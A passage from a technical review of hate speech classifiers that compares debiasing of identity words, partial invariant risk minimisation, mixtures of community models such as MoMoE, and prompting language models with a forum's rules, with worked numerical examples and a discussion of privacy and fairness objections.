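| None | 73.6 | 17.4% | 64.0 | 23.6% |
| Delete identity words | 72.0 | 13.3% | 62.6 | 17.2% |
| Mask identity words | 72.3 | 9.1% | 62.0 | 11.8% |
| Delete other words | 72.7 | 18.0% | 63.9 | 25.6% |
| Mask other words | 72.8 | 16.5% | 63.9 | 23.2% |

Masking identity words halved false positives, both on the platform a classifier was trained on and on other platforms. But it lowered F1 in 11 of the 12 pairings of different training and test platforms. The largest loss, 6 points, was for a classifier trained on Reddit and tested on Stormfront.

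Removing a spurious feature should normally help a classifier in a new setting, so the loss suggests that these words are not entirely spurious. Hate speech by definition attacks a group, so a post that mentions a group is more likely to be hateful, even though the mention is not abusive in itself. A classifier that discards these mentions will miss some attacks, although treating a mention as sufficient evidence of hate is unfair.

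Removing the other words lowered performance by a little under a point on the training platform and did not improve it on the others. The test was not designed to assess the 2021 conjecture that discarding local features makes detection worse, though the result appears to support it. Ramponi and Tonelli chose words with high average scores across the four platforms, which tends to exclude local vocabulary. Their list also contains fragments such as "ing" and the plural "s", and removing these damages the text in ways unrelated to any community.

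They also tried filtering, keeping only the third of the posts on which a classifier's confidence fluctuated most. On average, this lowered F1 and raised false positives, both on the data set used for training and on others. Zhou and colleagues' success with "hard" tweets may therefore depend on the data set or the exact selection method.

### Debiasing results from 2025 and 2026

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) compared six standard debiasing methods for BERT on comments that mention race, gender or religion. None reduced every kind of bias the paper measured. One method adds copies of training comments with the identity swapped, for example "black" for "white". With this method, swapping the identity in a comment changed BERT's score by an average of 0.5 points, down from 3.2. But the difference in false positive rates between comments about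 Black and white people grew from 0.5 to 5.9 points, and the difference in miss rates grew from 10.0 to 18.5.

They had more success with input-based explanations, which estimate how much each word contributes to a prediction. One way to get an estimate is to hide a word and measure how much the score changes. Wang and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective for relying on identity words:

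total loss = error on the toxicity label + α × average contribution of the identity words.

This narrowed the differences in miss rates for race, gender and religion, usually with little loss of accuracy. The explanations were also good for finding individual biased predictions, but they were not reliable for choosing the fairest of several models. Swapping the identities in a set of comments and measuring the effect directly worked better for that.

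In the experiments on Civil Comments described earlier, Surana also measured how far a classifier's scores were from the actual share of toxic comments. For comments that mention white people, the average discrepancy was 9 points under ordinary training and 26 points after reweighting. Group DRO made the discrepancies nearly equal across groups, but did so by raising the discrepancy for comments with no identity mention from 1 point to about 12. Setting a separate threshold for each identity barely narrowed the difference in error rates between comments about white people and other comments, from 19.9 to 19.7 points, and widened the difference for comments about Muslims from 9.3 to 11.2.

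These studies deal with mentions of a group rather than the way its members write. Penalising identity words requires a list of them, and no short list covers the grammar and spelling of a dialect. Halevy and colleagues tried an earlier version of this method on AAE, targeting the n-word and constructions with "ass". False positives on AAE fell from 22.9% to 20.6% with the Founta tweets but rose from 30.0% to 39.2% with a combination of four collections.

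## Keeping community-specific features: partial invariance and community-aware models

If an expression changes meaning between communities, the classifier needs a way to determine which meaning applies. The simplest solution is to train a separate model for each community, as Kim and colleagues did for 97 subreddits. But that takes a lot of labelled data and leaves a new community with no model. Researchers have tried several compromises, beginning with the method that accompanied the 2021 conjecture.

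### Partial invariance

Partial invariance (P-IRM), which Choraria and colleagues proposed in 2021, applies the invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalty only within a group of similar environments.

In the two-forum example, a local expression is hostile on Forum A and friendly on Forum B. Suppose a developer has several forums of each kind and trains a model on those like A. The expression relates to toxicity in the same way on all of them, so the model can use it without being penalized. The reliability of user reports varies even among these forums, so the model drops the number of reports as a signal.

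The 2021 version sorts all the training environments into groups and trains one IRM model per group. In the 2023 version, Choraria and colleagues start from a target community and choose the training environments closest to it. They then use these in one of two ways:

- **Partitioning** trains only on the chosen environments and applies the penalty to them.
- **Conditioning** minimises the error over all the training environments but applies the penalty only to the chosen ones.

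Conditioning uses more data, but the distant environments still influence the model. Suppose there are three forums like A and one like B, and the developer wants a model for A. Partitioning gives the expression its correct weight of 1, and the error on Forum A is 1, the lowest possible. Under conditioning, the data from Forum B pull the weight down to 0.5, and the error on Forum A rises to 1.29. Ordinary training (ERM) on all four forums would give an error of 1.25. Conditioning should therefore help mainly when the chosen environments have too little data to train a model alone.

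### What Theorem 1 requires

Theorem 1 of the 2023 paper gives conditions under which P-IRM will keep a particular local feature. In its model, each environment has a true weight for each of c features. One feature has the same weight in every environment, and the other weights are drawn at random from a list of possible values, separately for each environment.

The developer can use an oracle, an imaginary source of perfect information, to learn whether an environment's weights differ from the target community's for at most δ features, where δ is less than (c − 2)/2. The local feature must be fairly stable, meaning that if it has k possible weights, every other varying feature must have more than αk, for some α greater than 1. There must also be a training environment in which only the universal feature and this local feature matter.

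If the developer trains on the m environments that the oracle approves, IRM recovers the local feature with a probability of at least

(p ÷ (p + 1))ᵐ, where p = (c − 1 − δ) × α ÷ δ.

If two communities agree about nearly everything, they probably also agree about an expression whose meaning seldom changes. With 20 features, δ = 2 and α = 2, p is 17. The guarantee is then 75% for five environments and 56% for ten. It weakens with more environments because each added one might use the expression differently.

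In this model, if the local feature has two possible weights and each of the other 18 varying features has five, only about one environment in three billion would be a close enough neighbour to pass the oracle's test. Choraria and colleagues concede that the worst-case number of environments is infeasible, but say IRM can often find the right features from just two. Real gaming forums also share much of their language, so near neighbours should be far more common than in the theorem, which treats environments as independent random draws.

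The distance itself is harder to obtain, because the oracle compares the true effects of features, which nobody can observe. The 2023 experiments use stand-ins, such as the number of years between two sets of texts. For forums, a developer might try the overlap in members or vocabulary, but words may still have different effects in forums that look similar. When Zhan and colleagues tested whether moderation models transferred better between subreddits with similar descriptions or rules, they found almost no connection.

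*An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* (2023) reports the same difficulty in deciding how to split online comments into environments when nobody knows what form the misleading correlation takes. Its experiments tested splits by comment date and by the number of identity attributes mentioned.

### Tests of partial invariance

The 2021 paper tested the idea on 24 simulated environments. Each contained numbers from two bell curves whose averages were 1 apart, and the classifier had to find a threshold that separated them. Both curves shifted by a fixed amount from one environment to the next. Choraria and colleagues divided the environments into 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 12 or 24 groups of neighbouring environments.

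Grouping helps because the best threshold differs between environments. If the step and the standard deviation are both 0.1, the best threshold is 1.5 in the first environment and 3.8 in the last. A single threshold halfway between them gets about 29% of all cases wrong. With six groups of four neighbouring environments, a threshold in the middle of each group gets almost every case right.

The paper also measured fairness, which it defined as equal error rates across environments. When neighbouring environments overlapped heavily, a single IRM model was fairer but less accurate, and using more groups increased accuracy but reduced fairness. But even a useless classifier can have equal error rates, since a threshold far outside the data gets exactly half the cases wrong in every environment. In one setting, where the classes were well separated and the environments overlapped little, grouping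 seemed to improve both fairness and accuracy.

The simulation assumed the developer knew which environments were neighbours and which group each new case belonged to. The paper says it is unclear how to get either piece of information for real data.

The 2023 paper used real data and treated periods of time as environments. The tasks were to predict house prices from house features, to label scientific terms in computer science texts, and to tell which of two conferences had published a paper. The models were trained on older data and tested on newer data. The "recent data" columns below leave out the oldest periods.

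| Task and measure | ERM, all data | ERM, recent data | IRM, all data | P-IRM, partitioning | P-IRM, conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.475 | 0.431 | 0.522 | 0.427 | 0.490 |
| Scientific terms, accuracy | 0.800 | 0.804 | 0.795 | 0.795 | 0.812 |
| Conference, accuracy | 0.862 | 0.875 | 0.846 | 0.882 | 0.853 |

P-IRM clearly beat IRM on house prices, lowering the error from 0.522 to 0.427. But ordinary training on the same recent decades reached 0.431, and that gap of 0.004 is smaller than the variation between runs. Compared with ordinary training on all the data, P-IRM reduced the error by 0.048, and leaving out the two oldest decades accounts for 0.044 of that. In the conference task, choosing recent data likewise accounts for 1.3 of the 2 points gained. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training on relevant data rather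 than from the invariance penalty.

The penalty may still reduce worst-case error. For houses from the decade that each model predicted worst, the error was 0.873 with P-IRM and 0.963 with ordinary training on the same data. On scientific terms, the best P-IRM score was 1.2 points above ordinary training on all the data, but this could be due to chance, since each method had three runs and the standard deviations were about a point.

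Partitioning can also lower accuracy. In a test on pictures of cats and dogs, one version of P-IRM was 49% accurate at one of the four distances between training and test pictures, while IRM was 76% accurate. Adding some pictures from the other training environment raised P-IRM's accuracy to 73%.

None of these tests, including those in the 2023 appendix, involves hate speech, and the team does not appear to have published one that does since. A developer who tries P-IRM on forums should compare it with ordinary training on the same chosen forums, because without that baseline there is no way to tell whether the penalty helped.

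### Mixtures of community models

A developer can also train models for a few communities and combine them to judge comments from others. MoMoE, the system that Goyal and colleagues built from seven subreddits, does this in four steps:

1. An allocator estimates how relevant each of the seven models is to a new comment. One version tries to guess the comment's subreddit. Another measures how similar the comment is to those from each subreddit.
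2. The most relevant models each vote to remove or keep the comment.
3. The system takes a majority vote or weights the votes by relevance.
4. A language model turns the votes into a short explanation for the moderators, including how far the models agreed.

On unfamiliar subreddits, both allocators reached MoMoE's best F1 of 0.72 when the system took a majority vote.

The allocators differed more when the system weighted the votes. For 73% of comments, the allocator that predicted the subreddit was so confident that a single model determined the outcome. The similarity allocator spread its weights more evenly, and F1 was 4 to 5 points higher. For an unfamiliar community, combining votes from several partly relevant models seems to work better than treating it as a copy of one known community.

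For the seven familiar subreddits, the mixture is unnecessary if the platform knows where the user posted the comment. With the language model Mistral, sending each comment to its own subreddit's model gave an average F1 of 0.760, compared with 0.736 for the mixture. The mixture's largest loss was in r/changemyview, a debating forum, where F1 fell from 0.918 to 0.867.

MoMoE also flags too many comments. With the language model Llama and the similarity allocator, precision was 0.63 and recall 0.73 on test data in which moderators had removed half the comments. Those figures imply that the system wrongly flagged roughly 43% of acceptable comments. A version with models for types of violation, such as incivility, had a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.80, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 71%.

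Goyal and colleagues also tested on two subreddits with a more realistic removal rate of 5%. On r/Overwatch, the best version had an AUC of 0.90 but a macro F1 of only 0.49, the score of a system that never flags anything. It ranked the comments well, but its cutoff was far too low for a forum where most comments are acceptable. An operator would have to reset the cutoff for each community using ordinary traffic from that community.

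### The cost of misidentifying the community

Community-aware models are only as good as their information about the community. The two-forum example shows how much a mistake can cost. A model that knows the forum has an error of 1. If it mistakes one forum for the other, it gives the local expression a weight of +1 instead of −1, or the reverse. The weight is then off by 2, which adds 2² to the error and makes it 5. If it misidentifies the forum for a share r of comments, its average error is

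(1 − r) × 1 + r × 5 = 1 + 4r.

IRM's error is 2, so the community-aware model does better only if r is below 25%. When Forum A supplies three quarters of the comments, ERM's error is 1.75, so the community-aware model beats it only if r is below about 19%.

The requirement becomes stricter when one forum dominates. If Forum A supplies a share s of the comments, the community-aware model beats ERM only if r is less than s × (1 − s). When s is 90%, r must be below 9%. Assuming that every comment comes from Forum A would give an r of 10%, which is too high.

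These limits apply to a model that treats its guess as certain. If the rate of wrong guesses, r, is known, the model can instead give the expression a weight of 1 − 2r when it guesses Forum A and the opposite weight when it guesses Forum B. Its error is then 1 + 4r(1 − r).

| Misidentified comments | Error if the model commits | Error if the model hedges |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.40 | 1.36 |
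| 19% | 1.75 | 1.61 |
| 25% | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 3.00 | 2.00 |

A hedging model beats ERM up to a misidentification rate of 25% and is never worse than IRM. At 50%, the guess about the community contains no information, so the model gives the expression no weight and becomes the IRM model.

The average can hide an unfair distribution of mistakes. If the model misidentifies 10% of all comments, and all of those come from Forum B, which supplies a quarter of the total, then it misidentifies 40% of Forum B's comments. Its error there is 2.6 if it commits to its guesses. Forum B's users would be better off with IRM, whose error is 2, even though the model's overall average is only 1.40.

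Mistakes increase the error less if the expression is merely uninformative on Forum B. The weight is then off by 1 instead of 2, and the average error is 1 + r. The community-aware model beats IRM when r is below 75%. It still beats ERM only when r is below about 19%, because ERM also does better in this case.

MoMoE's allocator misidentified the subreddit for 22% of comments from the seven it was trained to recognize. In the two-forum example, a model that relied entirely on guesses this accurate would do better than IRM but worse than ERM. But real subreddits are rarely exact opposites, and using the mixture instead of the correct model lowered F1 by only 2.4 points. Often, no guess is necessary because the platform records where each comment appeared.

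### Giving a model the community's rules and past decisions

An operator who uses a language model can describe the community in the prompt instead of training a model for it. In Kim and colleagues' Reddit experiments, giving ChatGPT just the subreddit's name helped.

Naming the community helped less in *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models could predict which comments a subreddit's users would vote up. Adding the subreddit's name and description raised the AUC of three prompted models by 1 to 3 points, to at most 0.61, while separately trained classifiers reached 0.74. For Gemma, a small language model trained on the task, the community information added 1 point and the comment being replied to added another 5. The preceding conversation may therefore clarify a local meaning better than the forum's name does.

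They also found that separate training mattered less for stronger classifiers. Models trained on individual subreddits beat a pooled model by 4 points of AUC with a simple logistic regression, but by only 1 point with ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT. A stronger model may infer the community, or the relevant meaning, from the rest of the text. Unpopular text is not necessarily toxic, so the size of these gains may not carry over to hate speech.

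Past decisions can convey standards that nobody has written down. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two models, Jev and Laya, that read ordinary text but return a choice or a probability instead of a written answer. For each Reddit comment, they retrieved the five most similar earlier cases from the same subreddit, along with the decision in each. They compared runs with and without these precedents, keeping the list of rules the same. With precedents, Jev generally became better at picking the rule that a comment broke. Laya often flagged more or fewer comments without getting better at telling violations from acceptable comments.

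A language model may also struggle to apply local moderation rules that contradict the judgments it learned in training, as *GMP* (2026) found in a benchmark of more than 20 models. A prompt explaining that a group uses a slur affectionately might therefore have less effect than its author expects. An operator can test this by giving the model the same posts with opposite rules and counting how many decisions change.

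### Relearning local features without labels

A new community may have plenty of posts but no labels. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, propose using the features that mean the same everywhere to work out what the others mean in the new place. Applied to a forum, their method would work like this:

1. Train a classifier on stable features, such as explicit threats, using labelled data from other communities.
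2. Run it on the new forum's posts to produce provisional labels.
3. Train a second classifier to predict those labels from the local expressions.
4. Correct the second classifier for the first one's known error rates.
5. Combine the two classifiers' predictions.

The correction in the fourth step is

true share toxic = (share flagged + ε₀ − 1) ÷ (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1),

where ε₁ is the share of toxic posts that the stable classifier labels correctly and ε₀ is the share of harmless posts that it labels correctly.

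Suppose that a third of the new forum's posts are toxic, ε₁ is 80% and ε₀ is 90%. If the stable classifier flags 66% of posts with a certain expression, the formula gives the share that are toxic as (0.66 − 0.1) ÷ 0.7, or 80%. If it flags only 17% of posts with the same expression on another forum, the share there is 10%. The method has learned from unlabelled posts that the expression makes a post more likely to be toxic on one forum and less likely on the other.

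The last step multiplies the odds from the two classifiers and divides by the overall odds, which here are 1 to 2. Suppose the stable classifier gives a post a 50% probability of being toxic, or odds of 1. On the hostile forum, the expression has odds of 4, so the combined odds are 1 × 4 ÷ ½ = 8, a probability of 89%. If the friendly forum has the same overall odds, the combined odds there are 2/9, a probability of 18%.

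The theory assumes that the stable and local features are independent once the true label and the community are known. Among harmless posts on one forum, for example, those with the local expression must be no more likely than others to contain words that trigger the stable classifier. Gamers' slang could easily violate this assumption, since harmless talk about ambushing another player also tends to mention killing.

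The formula would also give wrong estimates if the stable classifier were biased against a dialect. Suppose no posts with a certain spelling from African American English (AAE) are toxic, but the classifier flags 30% of them, instead of the usual 10% of harmless posts. The formula would estimate that 29% of the posts with this spelling are toxic, and the method would relearn the bias as if it were valid information about the community's language. Before using the method, a developer should have people who know the dialect check the provisional labels.

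Eastwood and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and images, but not on text. On coloured digits like those in the original IRM experiment, it raised accuracy from 70.6% to 88.1%, close to the 89.9% that a model trained on labelled test data achieved. On photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, relearning gained 2 to 3 points. The method also worked on one simulated data set that violated the independence assumption, reaching 88.6%. The researchers suggest that the violation may have been weak, or that a looser condition is enough.

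The method needs a stable classifier with accurate probabilities, and toxicity researchers may not have one yet. In the Civil Comments experiment, IRM's test accuracy for comments about Black people was only about 58%. In principle, a classifier barely better than chance is enough, given enough unlabelled posts. But if it labels 58% of each class correctly, ε₀ + ε₁ − 1 is 0.16, so the correction multiplies any error in the share of posts flagged by about 6.

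### Objections to community-aware moderation

A model that adapts to each forum might adapt to the norms of a hateful one. If the labels come from the forum's own moderators, and they tolerate racist abuse, the model will learn not to flag it.

Whether a model should keep community-specific features depends on what it has to predict. Choraria and colleagues' 2021 paper contrasts forums that welcome diversity, where mentioning an identity is usually harmless, with forums that routinely disparage minorities. If the labels follow one definition of abuse across all forums, knowing that a forum is hostile should make the model more likely to flag such mentions. A platform can therefore use information about the community to interpret a post and apply a common rule to decide whether it is allowed.

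Most communities would probably accept a common minimum standard. Overt racism and homophobia broke the norms of nearly all the subreddits that Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied. *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media* (2024), which examined the rules of independently run servers on the social network Mastodon, found that most administrators wanted to keep out violent or harmful content. Still, the administrators of a hateful server may not count attacks on their targets as harm, so a platform cannot let each community set its own minimum.

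Privacy is a harder problem on networks without separate forums, such as Twitter, where a community-aware model would have to infer a user's dialect or group from their posts. That amounts to profiling, and a record suggesting that someone is Black or transgender could harm them if it leaked or if the authorities demanded it. The inference is also unreliable, as the mistaken dialect estimate in Halevy and colleagues' experiment showed.

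Using the forum as context avoids most of this, since the platform already knows where a post appeared. Where there is no forum, the preceding conversation may be enough, or users could choose to provide information about themselves. But people could falsely claim to belong to a group and then use its slurs as insults, so a platform should not treat such a claim as proof that a post is harmless.

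Small communities rarely have enough data for their own model. According to *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026), an earlier study of 15 subreddits collected 5,000 removed and 5,000 other comments from each, and used 8,000 of these for training. If moderators remove 5% of comments, a forum needs about 100,000 comments to produce 5,000 removals. Partitioning makes the shortage worse, and Choraria and colleagues advise using IRM or ERM instead when data are very scarce.

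A small forum can borrow from others through a mixture like MoMoE. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025) suggests that platforms offer new communities "starter packs" of common rules, which could also go into a language model's prompt. But MoMoE's low scores on r/hillaryclinton suggest that borrowing works worst for communities unlike the ones that supplied the data. A forum whose members write in AAE could inherit other forums' mistakes about its dialect. If its members labelled a few hundred posts, they could at least see how often that happens.

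Finally, posts may be shared outside the community they were written for, and a joke from a gaming forum may reach people who read it as a threat. On Pleroma, a network of independently run servers, each server decides how to treat posts that arrive from others. *Exploring Content Moderation in the Decentralised Web* (2021) counted 330 servers, with 46,691 users, that had a policy restricting material from particular servers. It also counted 42 servers, some possibly among the 330, that filtered posts by keyword.

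Where a post was first written is usually the better guide to what its author meant, while where it is shared determines who might be hurt and whose rules apply, so a classifier may need to know both. A reclaimed slur among friends does not become an insult because a stranger sees it, but it does if the stranger reposts it to mock the author. A platform can record the original forum when users share a post with the built-in button. If they copy the text or post a screenshot instead, the classifier has to judge the words without that record.
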